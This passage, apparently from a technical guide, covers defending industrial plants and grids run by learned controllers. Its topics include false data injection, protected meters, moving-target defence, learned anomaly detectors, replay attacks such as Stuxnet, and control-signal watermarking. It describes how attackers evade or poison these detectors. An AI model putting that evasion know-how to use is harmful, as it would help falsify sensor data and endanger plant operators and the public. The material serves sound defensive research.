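Accidental faults rarely satisfy the grid's equations, so the residual test still helps catch them. Anand and colleagues studied a chi-square test on a changing plant and calculated the largest error that an attacker who knows the model could introduce without raising the alarm rate by more than a chosen amount. An assessor can use this kind of calculation to find the worst error a test would miss, then feed that error to the controller in simulation.

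### Protecting a well-chosen set of meters

*Detecting False Data Injection Attacks on DC State Estimation* shows that an operator can detect these coordinated changes by protecting a set of basic measurements, and that protecting such a set is also necessary. A basic set contains just enough meters to determine the whole state. The reason takes only a few lines. Let $H_P$ be the rows of $H$ for the protected meters. An attacker can't change those readings, so a hidden change must satisfy

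$$H_P\,c = 0$$

If the protected meters determine the whole state, the only solution is $c = 0$, which means no change at all.

In the loop, any two meters form a basic set. If meters 1 and 3 are protected, meter 2 has to show their sum, and any significant false value on it will break the equation. Protecting only meter 2 isn't enough, because an attacker could raise meter 1's reading by 30 MW and lower meter 3's by the same amount without changing the sum.

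In the simplified model, a basic set of line-flow meters covers lines that connect every bus without forming a loop. On the 300-bus grid, this set contains 299 meters, about a quarter of the total. Protecting them all could be expensive, but an operator can start with the part of the grid that the learned controller uses. Margossian and colleagues propose a way to choose meters that protect either a section or the whole network.

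If the residual test raises an alarm, the operator can also fall back on estimating the state from the protected meters alone, with less accuracy. But a basic set has no spare meters, so an accidental fault in any protected meter would corrupt that estimate. Protecting a few more would let the operator check the protected meters against each other.

Phasor measurement units (PMUs) can provide some of these independent readings. PMUs at both ends of a line directly measure the angle between them. If the angle from A to B corresponds to 30 MW and meter 1 shows 60 MW, one of the instruments is wrong. PMUs also help where there are no spare readings. If the loop had only meters 1 and 3, no equation would connect them and any error would go unnoticed, but a PMU measurement of one of the angles would allow a check. PMUs need accurate clocks and a separate network path.

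### Making the attacker's model outdated

Moving-target defence changes the grid so that false data built from an old model no longer fit. D-FACTS devices, which are small devices on some transmission lines, can adjust a line's reactance, which affects how power divides between routes. Operators normally use them to control power flow.

Suppose the operator raises the reactance of the line from A to C by 10 percent. The true flows shift, and now satisfy

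$$z_1 + z_3 = 1.1\,z_2$$

An attacker who still adds 30 MW to meters 1 and 2 raises the left side by 30 MW and the right side by 33 MW. The mismatch is only 3 MW, while ordinary meter noise produces mismatches of about 3.6 MW. A test with a 5 percent false-alarm rate would detect the attack only about 13 percent of the time. More accurate meters, larger reactance changes or a larger false value would make detection more likely.

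Detection can be just as weak on a larger grid. Wu, Liu and Liu (2026), in *Quantum-Assisted D-FACTS Scheduling for Moving Target Defense under Switching Limits*, simulated 16 adjustable devices on a 118-bus grid and looked for schedules that used few devices and switched them rarely. With three devices active at a time, the defense detected the least visible of the attacks in about 13 percent of noisy trials, at a nominal 5 percent false-alarm rate. In another operating period, the calculated minimum detection rate was only 11 percent, even with all 16 devices in use.

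Those percentages apply to a single test. Each new estimate brings another test, so a cumulative sum could eventually detect a persistent attack, although the controller might act on false data in the meantime. Wu and colleagues also kept the false data fixed after the grid changed and did not test an attacker who updates the model.

Xiao and Weng's *Diversifying Moving Target Defense Against Adaptive Attacks Through Factorized Diffusion* (October 2026) addresses attackers who learn the defender's habits. Most existing methods choose one plan for each operating condition, so similar conditions produce similar plans, which an attacker can observe and learn. Xiao and Weng trained a generative model to produce many different plans for the same condition. On 118-bus and 300-bus grids, the model took about a tenth of the computing time of optimisation methods during operation, and it could generate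 alternatives when some devices were busy controlling power flow.

Changing the line settings wears the devices and may force power to take a more expensive route, and every plan has to keep voltages within limits. Xiao and Weng cite earlier analysis suggesting that hourly changes may be practical, given how long an attacker needs to learn the new model. The operator also has to give the estimator the new settings at the right moment, or healthy meters will appear to be wrong.

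*ROAM* (Haider, Mali and colleagues, 2026) has the data concentrator shuffle the labels on PMU readings instead of changing the lines. The control centre restores the labels using a shared secret number, called a seed, or predictions of what each sensor should show. An attacker who changes readings between the concentrator and the control centre no longer knows which meter each reading belongs to, so coordinated errors end up on the wrong meters and violate the grid's equations.

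In tests on three simulated grids, the method detected more than 93 percent of the falsified readings and kept stealthy attacks below 3 percent. The second figure counts only false values that reach their intended meter and escape detection, so it excludes undetected errors on other meters. Shuffling took less than 18 milliseconds on average in a real-time test.

The method depends heavily on keeping the seed secret. When all the labels were shuffled by seed and the seed was stolen, detection fell to about 8 percent. When fewer labels were shuffled, a stolen seed could make stealthy attacks more common than with no shuffling. Using predictions for some sensors limits this damage but takes longer. An RL agent chooses how many labels to shuffle and which recovery method to use, based partly on the estimated grid state, so the defence is itself a learned controller that relies on sensor data.

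The design also appears to offer little protection against readings falsified before they reach the concentrator, because those readings keep their correct labels through shuffling and unshuffling. It already requires an authenticated channel between the concentrator and the control centre to deliver the seed. A plant could use that channel to authenticate the readings themselves, which would stop tampering between the two points more directly.

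## Anomaly detectors learned from plant data

A mass balance can check the example tank because the tank's physics is simple. Few plants have a usable equation linking a pump's vibration to its bearing temperature and the viscosity of the liquid it moves, but a model can learn from past records how such readings normally behave together. An anomaly detector compares new readings with that learned behaviour and raises an alarm when they differ too much. It can use the same residual tests as an equation-based check.

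### When a learned detector is worth having

The tank doesn't need a learned detector, because its mass balance requires no training and an alarm points to just three instruments. Learning is more useful when many sensors each carry a little information about the others. Suppose 25 sensors can each predict a reactor temperature with a typical error of 5 °C. One prediction isn't much help, but if the errors are independent, the average of all 25 has a typical error of only 1 °C. Real sensors share some disturbances, so the gain is usually smaller.

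A model can also find relationships that an engineer might overlook. The Secure Water Treatment (SWaT) testbed uses treated water from its sixth stage to clean a filter in its third. Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026) show in *Knowledge-Assisted Multi-Graph Dependency Learning for Multivariate Time Series Anomaly Detection* that, as a result, the signals from a valve and a pressure sensor in one stage change together with those from a pump and a flow meter in the other.

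Learned detectors also help when a plant's operating conditions change. A model that receives the production rate as an input can predict high pressure at full output and low pressure at half output, while a single fixed limit has to allow both. But the model can only do this for conditions in its training records, so a new product or a replaced pump can make a healthy plant look abnormal.

### From readings to an anomaly score

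A forecasting detector works in five steps:

1. Engineers collect records of normal operation and remove known faults.
2. They train a model to predict each sensor's next reading from the recent readings of all the sensors.
3. They run the model on normal data and record how large its errors usually are for each sensor.
4. In operation, the detector subtracts each prediction from the actual reading and scales the error by that sensor's usual errors.
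5. It combines the scaled errors into one anomaly score and compares the score with a threshold.

Lee and colleagues use the largest scaled error as the score:

$$\mathcal{A}(t) = \max_i \frac{|x_i(t) - \hat{x}_i(t)| - m_i}{q_i}$$

Here $x_i$ is the reading from sensor $i$, $\hat{x}_i$ is its forecast, $m_i$ is the median error in normal operation, and $q_i$ is the width of the range containing the middle half of those errors. If the tank's level errors have a median of 2 mm and a $q$ of 2 mm, an error of 12 mm gives a score of 5. Taking the maximum works well for one faulty sensor, but small errors on many sensors would show up better in a sum.

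How far ahead the model forecasts also matters. In a one-second forecast, the drift in the tank's level sensor would be too small to distinguish from noise, but a one-minute forecast that uses the flow meters would expose it.

A reconstruction detector tries to reproduce its input readings rather than forecast new ones. It usually uses an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses the readings into fewer numbers and then tries to recover the originals. For the tank, the inputs could be the level a minute ago, the level now, and the average inflow and outflow in between. The mass balance determines any one of these from the other three, so three numbers can describe every genuine combination. An autoencoder with three numbers in its middle layer learns to reproduce those combinations. When the sensor slips, the four readings no longer satisfy the mass balance, and the network cannot reproduce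 them all. If the middle layer is too large, the network might copy the false reading.

Part of the reconstruction error may appear on healthy sensors, just as state estimation spread one meter's 30 MW error over three meters. Principal component analysis (PCA) is a simpler version of the same idea that learns only linear relationships.

To reduce false alarms, many detectors raise an alarm only after the error has exceeded the threshold for several samples in a row. *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors* (Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues, 2022) gives ten samples as an example. In the tank, ten samples take ten seconds, during which the level can rise 50 mm.

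### Learning which sensors should agree

With 100 sensors there are 4,950 possible pairs, and most have little to do with each other. A graph model learns which relationships matter. *Graph Neural Network-Based Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series* (2021) introduced a widely used example, the Graph Deviation Network (GDN). It gives each sensor a list of numbers, initially random, and adjusts these lists during training to improve its forecasts. The similarity of two sensors' lists $e_i$ and $e_j$ is

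$$C_{ij} = \frac{e_i \cdot e_j}{\|e_i\|\,\|e_j\|}$$

For each sensor, the model selects the few other sensors most similar to it and forecasts its reading from their recent values, using a learned weight for each. A sensor gets a high anomaly score when its readings no longer fit those of the selected sensors.

Lee and colleagues found that GDN missed some of the links between the filter-cleaning sensors in stages three and six. They built a model with three graphs. One can link any sensors, another links only sensors in the same stage, and the third links only sensors in neighbouring stages. An engineer can use a process diagram to find each sensor's stage and which stages are neighbours.

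The new model's F1 score, which balances false alarms against missed attack time, was 0.82 on SWaT, compared with 0.73 for GDN. On WADI, the water-distribution testbed, it scored 0.65 and GDN scored 0.42. But a version without the two diagram-based graphs scored 0.78 on SWaT and 0.59 on WADI, so about three-quarters of the gain on WADI came from other design changes. The full model still missed 28 percent of the attack time on SWaT and 43 percent on WADI.

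A graph can also help operators trace an alarm to its source. In *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network*, Koistinen, Hellsten and colleagues (2026) detected 20 of the 41 attacks in the 2015 SWaT data and identified an affected component in 15 of them. When an attack spread through the plant, devices reacting to it often had larger errors than the falsified sensor. One attack on a level sensor took about 38 minutes to trigger an alarm. The example tank can overflow in two minutes, so it would still need its simpler checks.

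### A forecasting model without plant training

Training a detector for every plant takes effort, and a plant may not have clean records to train on. Google trained TimesFM, a general forecasting model, on billions of data points from many fields, and it can predict a signal from its recent history alone. In June 2026, Anand and colleagues tested it as an attack detector without training it on the plant's data.

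The main test used a simulated 14-bus grid with 34 signals (14 frequencies and 20 line flows), sampled 50 times a second. TimesFM forecast each signal from its previous 100 samples. The researchers used 200 clean samples to measure how the forecast errors normally vary together, then applied a chi-square test to new errors. When the test raised an alarm, the detector kept the suspect readings out of the history it used for later forecasts.

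In ten trials with replayed readings on all 34 signals, TimesFM raised alarms throughout, while a conventional detector with an accurate model of the grid raised them only at the start. Another attack used full knowledge of the grid model to stay hidden from the conventional detector for about a second. That detector raised no alarm, but TimesFM detected the attack in every trial.

The replay test was easier than usual because the recording contained only 11 samples, so the same 0.22 seconds repeated over and over. A long recording of calm operation has far fewer joins between repeats and should be easier to forecast, which would make the replay harder to detect. TimesFM also had a slightly raised false-alarm rate here, which the researchers attribute to the small amount of clean data.

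The attacker in the grid tests didn't know about TimesFM. In a smaller simulation of a mass on a spring, with one sensor, Anand and colleagues let an attacker query TimesFM and try to evade both detectors. The attacker could cause only about one-ninetieth as much error as when evading the conventional detector alone. This is a good reason to run two different detectors together, although the attacker's search was short and a more persistent attacker might do better.

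The researchers also used the spring to test replacing corrupted readings with forecasts. Once TimesFM detected false data from the only sensor, its forecasts replaced that sensor's readings. Over 20 trials, the estimated state was closer to the truth than without the replacement. But a frictionless spring is easy to predict because it repeats the same motion indefinitely, and no controller was acting on it. In the tank, a forecast based on past levels would miss the effect of the controller suddenly opening the inflow. The grid tests did not include replacement readings, so the spring trials are weak support for running a plant on forecasts.

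### Forecasting each signal separately

The main limitation of TimesFM in this design is that it forecasts each signal only from that signal's own past. The chi-square test connects the signals slightly by accounting for which forecast errors usually occur together, but it does not check whether the readings themselves agree.

In the example of the slipping level sensor, the level and both flow readings are constant and easy to forecast. The forecast errors therefore stay small even though the three readings are inconsistent, so TimesFM cannot replace the mass balance.

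*Exploring Zero-Shot Foundation Models for Multivariate Time Series Anomaly Detection* (Uray, Messineo and colleagues, 2026) tested TimesFM on SWaT data without training it on the plant. The model's prediction errors peaked when an anomaly began and ended but fell almost to zero in between, because it had adapted to the abnormal readings. Its F1 score was close to zero.

Anand and colleagues excluded alarm-triggering readings from the forecasting history, while Uray and colleagues' model continued to forecast from the anomalous data. The grid attack built from the model also lasted only about a second, whereas attacks on SWaT can last for hours. These differences probably explain much of the gap, but neither study tested them directly.

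Uray and colleagues also used the internal numbers that TimesFM computes from each signal as inputs to a standard anomaly detector. The detector scored 0.48, while PCA fitted to the plant's own normal data scored 0.83. *ChronosAD* (2026) reports better results from another general model, Chronos, with an added component trained for anomaly detection. Uray and colleagues could not tell whether the difference came from the general model, the detector added to it or the test data.

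Wen and Chen (2026), in *Do Time-Series Foundation Models Pay Off for Industrial Monitoring?*, also found that the benefit depended on the task. They measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a detector scores an abnormal example higher than a normal one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. On simulated jet engines nearing failure, a small autoencoder trained on normal data had an AUC of 0.96, while a general model called MOMENT had an AUC of 0.73 and took about 45 times as long per calculation.

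TimesFM did better on building electricity meters, where it had the lowest forecasting error. Its AUC for artificial faults was 0.72, slightly above the 0.70 of the best model fitted to the data. All the models were poor at detecting stuck, flat and delayed signals. A frozen-value test or a message timer works better for those faults.

### Generation control

Learned detectors have done better than existing checks on automatic generation control, which adjusts power stations to keep grid frequency and the flows between regions near their targets. Shereen, Kazari and Dán compared four detectors on a simulated three-region grid in *A Reinforcement Learning Approach to Undetectable Attacks against Automatic Generation Control*. Of the two existing detectors, one monitored the area control error, a weighted sum of the frequency and power-flow deviations, and the other compared the readings with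 a model of the grid.

All four detected the crude attacks perfectly. The table gives their AUC on the hardest attack, first with an accurate grid model and then with the model's parameters wrong by 20 percent:

| Detector | Accurate model | Inaccurate model |
|---|---|---|
| Area control error | 0.54 | 0.05 |
| Comparison with grid model | 0.56 | 0.38 |
| Autoencoder trained on normal data | 0.78 | 0.65 |
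| Neural network trained on labelled attacks | 0.9995 | 0.9989 |

A score far below 0.5 means the detector usually rated the grid as more normal during the attack than without one. The autoencoder's 0.78 is a better guide to how well a detector would catch an unfamiliar attack, because the labelled network was trained on examples of the same attacks. Shereen and colleagues warn that such networks usually do worse on new attacks and that real plants may lack accurate labels.

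Both learned detectors received the measurements, the area control error and the residuals from the grid model as inputs, so they added to the existing checks instead of replacing them. A plant could likewise give a learned detector its mass-balance residuals.

### When normal operation changes

A detector can work well for months and then become unusable because the plant has changed. Koistinen and colleagues set their model's threshold for about one false alarm every three hours. On data from the same testbed two years later, it raised three or four an hour. Adjusting the threshold with newer normal data brought the false-alarm rate back down, but the model no longer detected attacks well in data from 2019. Retraining on the newer data didn't solve this either.

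Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Detection Fail?*, found an even larger change within one SWaT recording. They set each detector's threshold so that 1 percent of the normal training data exceeded it. In the test data, four of the five detectors flagged about 80 percent of normal readings. The fifth, GeCo, which derives process models automatically from normal records, flagged only 1.3 percent. It did much worse on WADI, with an AUC of 0.68.

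Updating a detector's record of normal errors can reduce these alarms, but it can also teach the detector to accept an attack as normal. One attack in the SWaT data lasts ten hours, nearly as long as the 12-hour window that Shi and colleagues used for updates. Across the five detectors and three testbeds, the average AUC was 0.75 without updates and 0.76 when they updated every detector. It rose to 0.81 when they updated only the detectors whose errors had stayed high for most of the recording. They needed the whole recording to choose those detectors, so a live plant could not have used the same rule.

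Better predictions don't guarantee better detection. When Shi and colleagues modified GDN and reduced its prediction error on normal data by 27 percent on a third testbed, detection improved or worsened depending on whether they also updated the record of normal errors. Engineers should retest a detector after any retraining, even if its forecasts have improved.

### Misleading a learned detector

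An attacker can target the detector as well as the controller. In *Adversarial Attacks on Time-Series Intrusion Detection for Industrial Control Systems* (2020), Zizzo, Hankin and colleagues hid attacks on SWaT from a forecasting detector by controlling an average of 2.87 of the 12 monitored sensors. In *Stealthy, High-Impact False Data Injection Attacks in Smart Grid Using Physics-Constrained GAN* (2026), false grid data evaded ten learned detectors 84 percent of the time on average.

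Zizzo and colleagues assumed that the attacker could change the detector's data separately from the controller's. They cite earlier research that found no effective attack when the same false readings had to both evade detection and cause the intended physical damage. Protecting the path to the detector therefore helps, as does comparing the detector's inputs with the values the PLC used.

Kravchik and colleagues showed that false readings in a detector's retraining data can shift what it treats as normal until it misses a later attack. A plant that retrains its detector automatically needs to keep suspect readings out of that data.

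### When the detector and controller fail together

A learned controller and its detector may share a weakness if both learned from the same records, even if their designs differ. If a tank's level sensor reads low throughout the training period, the controller learns to overfill the tank and the detector learns that these readings are normal. A shared simulator with the wrong liquid density could cause the same problem.

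The risk can be much higher when the detector misses the same false readings that mislead the controller. Suppose 1 percent of false readings would cause a dangerous control action, and the detector misses 10 percent of all false readings. If the two failures are independent, one false reading in 1,000 is both dangerous and undetected. If the missed readings include all the dangerous ones, the figure is one in 100, the same as with no detector.

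Software research gives reason to expect that a plant's controller and its anomaly detector will sometimes fail together. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which independently written programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. People with similar training had made similar mistakes on the difficult cases. A later experiment with 48 programs written by AI coding agents also found many shared failures. These programs were written to a common specification, so the results can't show how often a controller and detector would fail together.

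Attacks make the overlap harder to estimate. Al-Eryani points out that existing safety guarantees for monitored controllers assume the monitor's errors are zero or random. An attacker violates that assumption by falsifying the readings that both the controller and its monitor use.

Training the detector on different data can help, and *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) lists this as one way to make learned components less alike. The records should come from a different period, ideally after technicians have checked the sensors against a manual measurement, because different data will not help if both sets contain the same calibration error. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) recommends using different algorithms or types of sensor, since duplicated learned components can share faults. An independent level switch on the tank would still work if the controller and detector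 had both learned to treat a sensor's falsely low readings as correct.

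## Detecting replayed and simulated readings

An attacker who replays genuine readings, recorded while the example tank was calm, can pass most of the earlier checks. The level stays in range, changes at a possible rate and has its usual 2 mm of noise. If the attacker recorded the two flow meters at the same time, the mass balance holds as well. A detector trained on normal records does not flag the replayed readings, because they came from normal operation. Meanwhile, the attacker can open the inflow and overfill the tank.

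Message counters reject a replay on the network, but not one that starts inside the PLC or the transmitter. In CITRIS's *TRUST Security Seminar*, Bruno Sinopoli, one of the first researchers to analyse replay attacks, compares them to intruders recording a security video and playing it back.

The best-known case is Stuxnet, malware discovered in 2010 that attacked a uranium enrichment plant in Iran. According to *Dynamic Watermarking* (2016), the malware took over the plant's computers and made the centrifuges spin so fast that they broke apart. Before each attack, it recorded 21 seconds of sensor values and then replayed them in a loop to deceive the alarm software and the control room. A learned controller relying on those values would also have received the replayed readings.

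A short loop repeats its noise exactly, which helped TimesFM detect a replay of 0.22 seconds. If the tank's PLC rounds the level to whole millimetres, two independent readings of a steady level match about 14 percent of the time, and 20 in a row match about once in $10^{17}$ tries. A plant could compare the last 20 readings with a year of uncompressed records and almost never get a false alarm. But this comparison finds only exact copies, so a stronger test has to use something the recording cannot contain.

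### When a residual test misses a replay

In 2009, Yilin Mo and Sinopoli worked out when a residual test can detect a replay. Liu, Mo and Johansson, in *Active Detection against Replay Attack*, describe the result. It covers a linear plant in steady operation with normally distributed noise. A model predicts each reading, and the controller's command is a fixed multiple $L$ of the estimated state. With $A$, $B$, $C$ and $K$ as in the earlier plant model, except that $K$ now corrects the estimate before the controller uses it, the predictions follow

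$$\hat{x}_{k+1} = \mathcal{A}\,\hat{x}_k + (A+BL)K\,y_k, \qquad \mathcal{A} = (A+BL)(I-KC)$$

During a replay, the readings $y_k$ are old ones. When the attacker recorded them, the predictions followed the same equation with the same readings. Let $e_k$ be the difference between today's prediction and the one made at the time of the recording. Subtracting the two equations leaves

$$e_{k+1} = \mathcal{A}\,e_k$$

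If $\mathcal{A}$ is stable, meaning that repeated multiplication by it shrinks any difference toward zero, the current predictions soon match those made during the recording. The residuals then match the recorded ones too, and the test raises alarms no more often than in normal operation. If $\mathcal{A}$ is unstable, the difference between the predictions grows until the test almost certainly detects the replay.

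Suppose the tank's controller corrects 7 percent of the estimated level error each second and $K$ is 0.1. Then $\mathcal{A} = 0.93 \times 0.9 = 0.837$. If the recording starts 20 mm away from the predicted level, the difference falls to 3.4 mm after ten seconds and 0.6 mm after 20. The test therefore has only a few seconds to raise an alarm, and it may not raise one at all if the recording starts near the present level.

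Chen, Cecilia and colleagues (2026), in *A Nonlinear Incremental Approach for Replay Attack Detection*, prove a similar result for nonlinear plants whose state estimates depend less and less on the estimator's starting point over time. Their proof allows any controller whose output has a Lipschitz bound, so it could cover a neural network if the rest of the loop meets the stability conditions. An engineer could make $\mathcal{A}$ unstable on purpose, but Chen and colleagues warn that an attacker might then destabilise the whole system just by replaying readings.

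### Adding a secret signal to the commands

Mo and Sinopoli's remedy was a watermark, a small secret random signal added to the control commands. It works as follows:

1. The controller computes its command as usual.
2. A random number generator draws a new value, which the plant adds to the command before it reaches the valve.
3. The detector receives a copy of that value through a protected path and predicts its effect on the next readings.
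4. Genuine readings show the predicted effect, so the residuals stay normal.
5. Replayed readings show the effect of an old random value, or of none, so the residuals grow.
6. The detector raises an alarm when the residuals stay too large or the expected trace is missing.

Aftabi, Hanchate and colleagues (2026), in *DynaMark*, calculate how much the residuals grow. For one reading and one command, the variance during a replay is approximately

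$$S = Q + H^2\,(U + U')$$

where $Q$ is the normal variance of the residual, $H$ is the effect of the command on the reading, and $U$ and $U'$ are the variances of the present and recorded watermarks.

A device that might falsify readings must not have access to the watermark. In Satchidanandan and Kumar, *Secure Control of Networked Cyber-Physical Systems*, the device at the actuator adds this random signal, and the sensor has no copy. For a linear plant with one input and one output, a malicious sensor then cannot distort its readings significantly without detection, whether it replays or invents them. If the watermarked commands cross a network, they should be encrypted as well as authenticated.

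A watermark also protects only the readings it affects. In the tank, a random change to the inflow alters the inflow and level readings, but not the outflow reading, which depends on downstream demand.

### Signal size, delay and cost

A larger watermark is easier to detect, but it disturbs the plant more. For example, suppose a secret coin toss every ten seconds decides whether to add 0.001 cubic metres per second to the tank's inflow or subtract it. Each adjustment changes the level by 1 mm before the next toss.

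The detector takes the measured change in level and subtracts the change expected without the watermark. It then reverses the sign if the toss called for less inflow. With genuine readings, the result averages 1 mm. With a recording, it averages zero, because the old tosses have nothing to do with the new ones. Noise of 2.8 mm makes a single result useless, so the detector averages $N$ of them and raises an alarm if the average is less than half the expected value. If this alarm limit is four standard deviations from the genuine average, a trace of $h$ millimetres requires

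$$N = \left(\frac{8 \times 2.83}{h}\right)^2 \approx \frac{512}{h^2}$$

| Flow added or subtracted | Trace in the level | Length of one test | Extra variation in the level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% of full inflow | 1 mm | 85 minutes | 1.2 mm |
| 4% of full inflow | 2 mm | 21 minutes | 2.3 mm |
| 8% of full inflow | 4 mm | 5 minutes | 4.6 mm |

The last column gives a standard deviation and assumes that the controller halves any earlier deviation every ten seconds. Each test catches about 99 percent of replays that last for the whole test, and false alarms occur less than once every three months. A replay that begins partway through a test may go undetected until the next one.

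Doubling the watermark's amplitude cuts the test time to a quarter but quadruples the variance it adds to the level. Liu and colleagues show more generally that, for linear plants, the extra control cost and the rise in the average chi-square value during a replay are both proportional to the watermark's variance. An engineer can therefore set a limit on the extra control cost and calculate the watermark that gives the best detection within that limit.

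None of these watermarks would detect a replay fast enough if it hid a fully open inflow, because the tank can overflow in two minutes. Watermarks are better suited to attacks that cause damage over hours. A better sensor with half the noise would cut the 85-minute test to 21 minutes.

The watermark may need to be above a minimum size to move the valve. Many valves stick slightly, so a change of 2 percent might not move them, and even genuine readings would then lack the watermark's trace. A missing trace can therefore mean a valve fault. Constant small movements also wear the valve.

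A different design adds the watermark to the sensor's output and removes it at the receiver, so it does not affect the process. Liu and colleagues note that this does not reduce control performance. But the sensor needs a processor and a shared secret, and a sensor with both could usually authenticate its messages instead.

### A watermark that changes strength

DynaMark uses reinforcement learning to set the watermark's strength. At each step, an agent receives the latest reading and the detector's belief, which is the estimated probability that an attack is under way. The agent then chooses the watermark's variance, up to a fixed cap. Its reward falls as the watermark and the disturbance to the machine grow, and rises as the belief approaches 0 or 1, whether or not the belief is correct.

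Aftabi and colleagues tested the detector on a digital emulator of a Siemens machine-tool controller. Partway through each run, the simulated attacker replaced the real readings with recorded ones while reversing the motor commands. The detector raised its first alarm after one time step in all 40 runs, and the belief reached at least 95 percent within 15 steps.

They also retrained the agent with different caps. The table gives the loss of control performance relative to the standard cap of 1:

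| Cap on watermark variance | Loss of control performance | Average delay | Attack steps with an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.4 | 16.5 steps | 25% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 17.9 steps | 34% |
| 1 | 1 | 1.0 step | 69% |
| 2 | 3 | 1.0 step | 86% |
| 4 | 15 | 1.0 step | 85% |

Raising the cap from 2 to 4 made control performance five times worse without improving detection. The delays at the two lowest caps varied widely between training runs, so the difference in delay between those caps means little.

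The agent also worked on a real stepper motor after training on an emulator built from the motor's data. Its estimated probability that a replay was under way reached 100 percent within five samples of the replay's start. In the emulator, a fixed watermark calculated from a single linear model of the motor either degraded control too much or was too weak to expose a replay, because the motor behaves differently at different speeds.

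These delays are much shorter than the tank's, largely because the machine tool is more precise. The emulator's noise had a standard deviation of about 0.003 percent of the target position, compared with 0.1 percent for the tank's level sensor. The alarm threshold also allowed false alarms on 0.5 percent of samples. At that rate, the tank would have 432 false alarms a day, although the belief combines many samples before it rises.

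Replaying calm readings recreates the conditions in which the agent has learned to keep the watermark weak. Aftabi and colleagues also tried a simple rule that strengthened the watermark as the belief rose, but it was slower or less reliable because the watermark stayed too weak at the start. An engineer should therefore set a minimum strength as well as a maximum.

### Watermarks for nonlinear plants

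The usual watermark calculations assume a linear plant, but a robot arm or chemical reactor can respond very differently to the same signal in different conditions. Chen and colleagues instead calculate a lower bound on the watermark's effect on the residuals during a replay and an upper bound on how much it disturbs the plant. Their algorithm maximises the first while keeping the second below a chosen limit. It can also adjust the controller and state estimator at the same time, which they call co-design.

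They simulated a robot with a single joint, running each case 1,000 times. One watermark came from coin tosses, and the other from a chaotic system, whose output follows fixed equations but never repeats. The table gives the share of replays detected and the average delay:

| Watermark | Limit on disturbance | Initial design | Co-design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 1 | 69.5%, 13.2 s | 99.6%, 6.0 s |
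| Coin toss | 4 | 100%, 1.2 s | 100%, 0.7 s |
| Chaotic | 1 | 87.4%, 10.3 s | 97.3%, 8.3 s |
| Chaotic | 4 | 100%, 3.8 s | 100%, 1.9 s |

At the lower limit, the slowest detections took almost 30 seconds. Co-design helped most at this limit, but it works by changing the gains of a simple feedback controller. Operators can't adjust a trained neural network that way, though they could still use the method to choose the watermark alone. The simulated attacker had no knowledge of the plant or the watermark.

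### Can a learned controller tolerate a watermark?

Neither project tested a watermark on a plant run by a learned controller. DynaMark's RL agent sets only the watermark, while conventional controllers or programmed commands move the machines. Aftabi and colleagues prove that the disturbance stays bounded if the existing control loop already damps small deviations, the controller's response to small changes is limited, and the watermark is capped. A neural network may meet these conditions, but this would need to be checked.

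*Dynamic Watermarking and Action-Conditioned Latent Dynamics for Secure Vision-Based Controllers* (2026) extends the method to camera-based controllers. An encoder condenses the images into a few numbers, and a cumulative-sum test checks for a mismatch. This suggests that watermarking can work without a hand-written plant model, but the result may not transfer to a distillation column, which responds far more slowly than most camera-guided machines.

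Many RL methods, which train controllers by trial and error, add random noise to the controller's actions during training so that it explores. The controller is therefore trained with commands that differ slightly from its own, so a watermark smaller than the training noise should cause little trouble. A controller fitted to plant records may not have been trained with such variations.

If the controller uses its previous command as an input, the plant also needs to record the command that the valve received, with the watermark included. Otherwise the controller will receive combinations of commands and readings that don't match its training. A controller that is still learning needs the same record, or it would credit the results to the wrong actions.

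The simplest test is to run the controller in its simulator with and without the watermark, under several operating conditions, and compare the highest tank level, valve movement and product quality. If the watermark does noticeable harm, the engineer can retrain the controller with the watermark on. The fallback controller needs the same test, since the watermark should keep running when that controller takes over.

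### Finding which signals are replayed

An alarm is more useful if it shows which readings to distrust. In *An Unsupervised Deep XAI Framework for Localization of Concurrent Replay Attacks*, Vasili, Dahm and Chatzidakis (2025) tried to identify these readings without a watermark, using data from Purdue University's small research reactor. In their scenario, the reactor shuts down quickly while a replay makes it appear to still be running at high power. They took 20 seconds of steady readings and repeated them five times, covering the first 100 seconds of the shutdown. They falsified between one and six of nine signals, including neutron counts, reactor power and control-rod positions.

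An autoencoder trained on full operating cycles and 20 shutdowns reconstructs each ten-second window of signals. If the reconstruction error is too large, a second stage replaces signals with their expected behaviour during a shutdown and measures how much the error changes. It uses these changes to calculate Shapley values, which divide the error among the signals. A signal that accounts for much of the error is probably false.

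With the chosen threshold, the first stage classified 96 to 98 percent of the seconds correctly in each of the six replays. The second stage identified 95 to 99 percent of each replayed signal's duration. It needed about ten seconds before a pattern emerged, and it kept marking signals as false for about ten seconds after the replay ended.

The scenario suits the method well because steady readings stand out when a reactor is shutting down. They would not stand out in this way if they were replayed during steady operation. The researchers also left three signals genuine in every test, so the autoencoder always had some true data to compare with the false. These signals show whether each control rod is moving. The first stage was 97 percent accurate on normal data. If that error rate is typical, it would wrongly flag nearly two minutes of every hour.

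Shapley values also depend on knowing what the plant should be doing. That is a reasonable assumption for an emergency shutdown, which follows a similar course each time, but it would be harder to meet with a learned controller that moves valves in ways operators don't expect.

### Readings from an attacker's simulator

Unlike a recording, a simulator can respond to new commands. An attacker who intercepts the watermarked commands and has an accurate model of the plant can therefore generate readings that contain the watermark's expected trace. If the watermark is no longer secret, the defender has to look for mistakes in the attacker's model.

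Replayed and simulated readings are difficult to detect when the plant has no model of its own. *Fundamental Limits of Man-in-the-Middle Attack Detection in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Rani and Franceschetti, 2026) proposes using what an RL controller has already learned. Many such controllers estimate the total future reward $\hat{Q}(x,u)$ that follows from taking action $u$ in state $x$. They also estimate the best total available from the next state $x'$, written $\hat{V}(x')$. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count.

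These estimates should agree with each other. The Bellman equation, the basic equation of reinforcement learning, requires the value of an action to equal the immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows, on average. Bellman deviation detection measures the gap at every step:

$$d = \hat{Q}(x,u) - r - \gamma\,\hat{V}(x')$$

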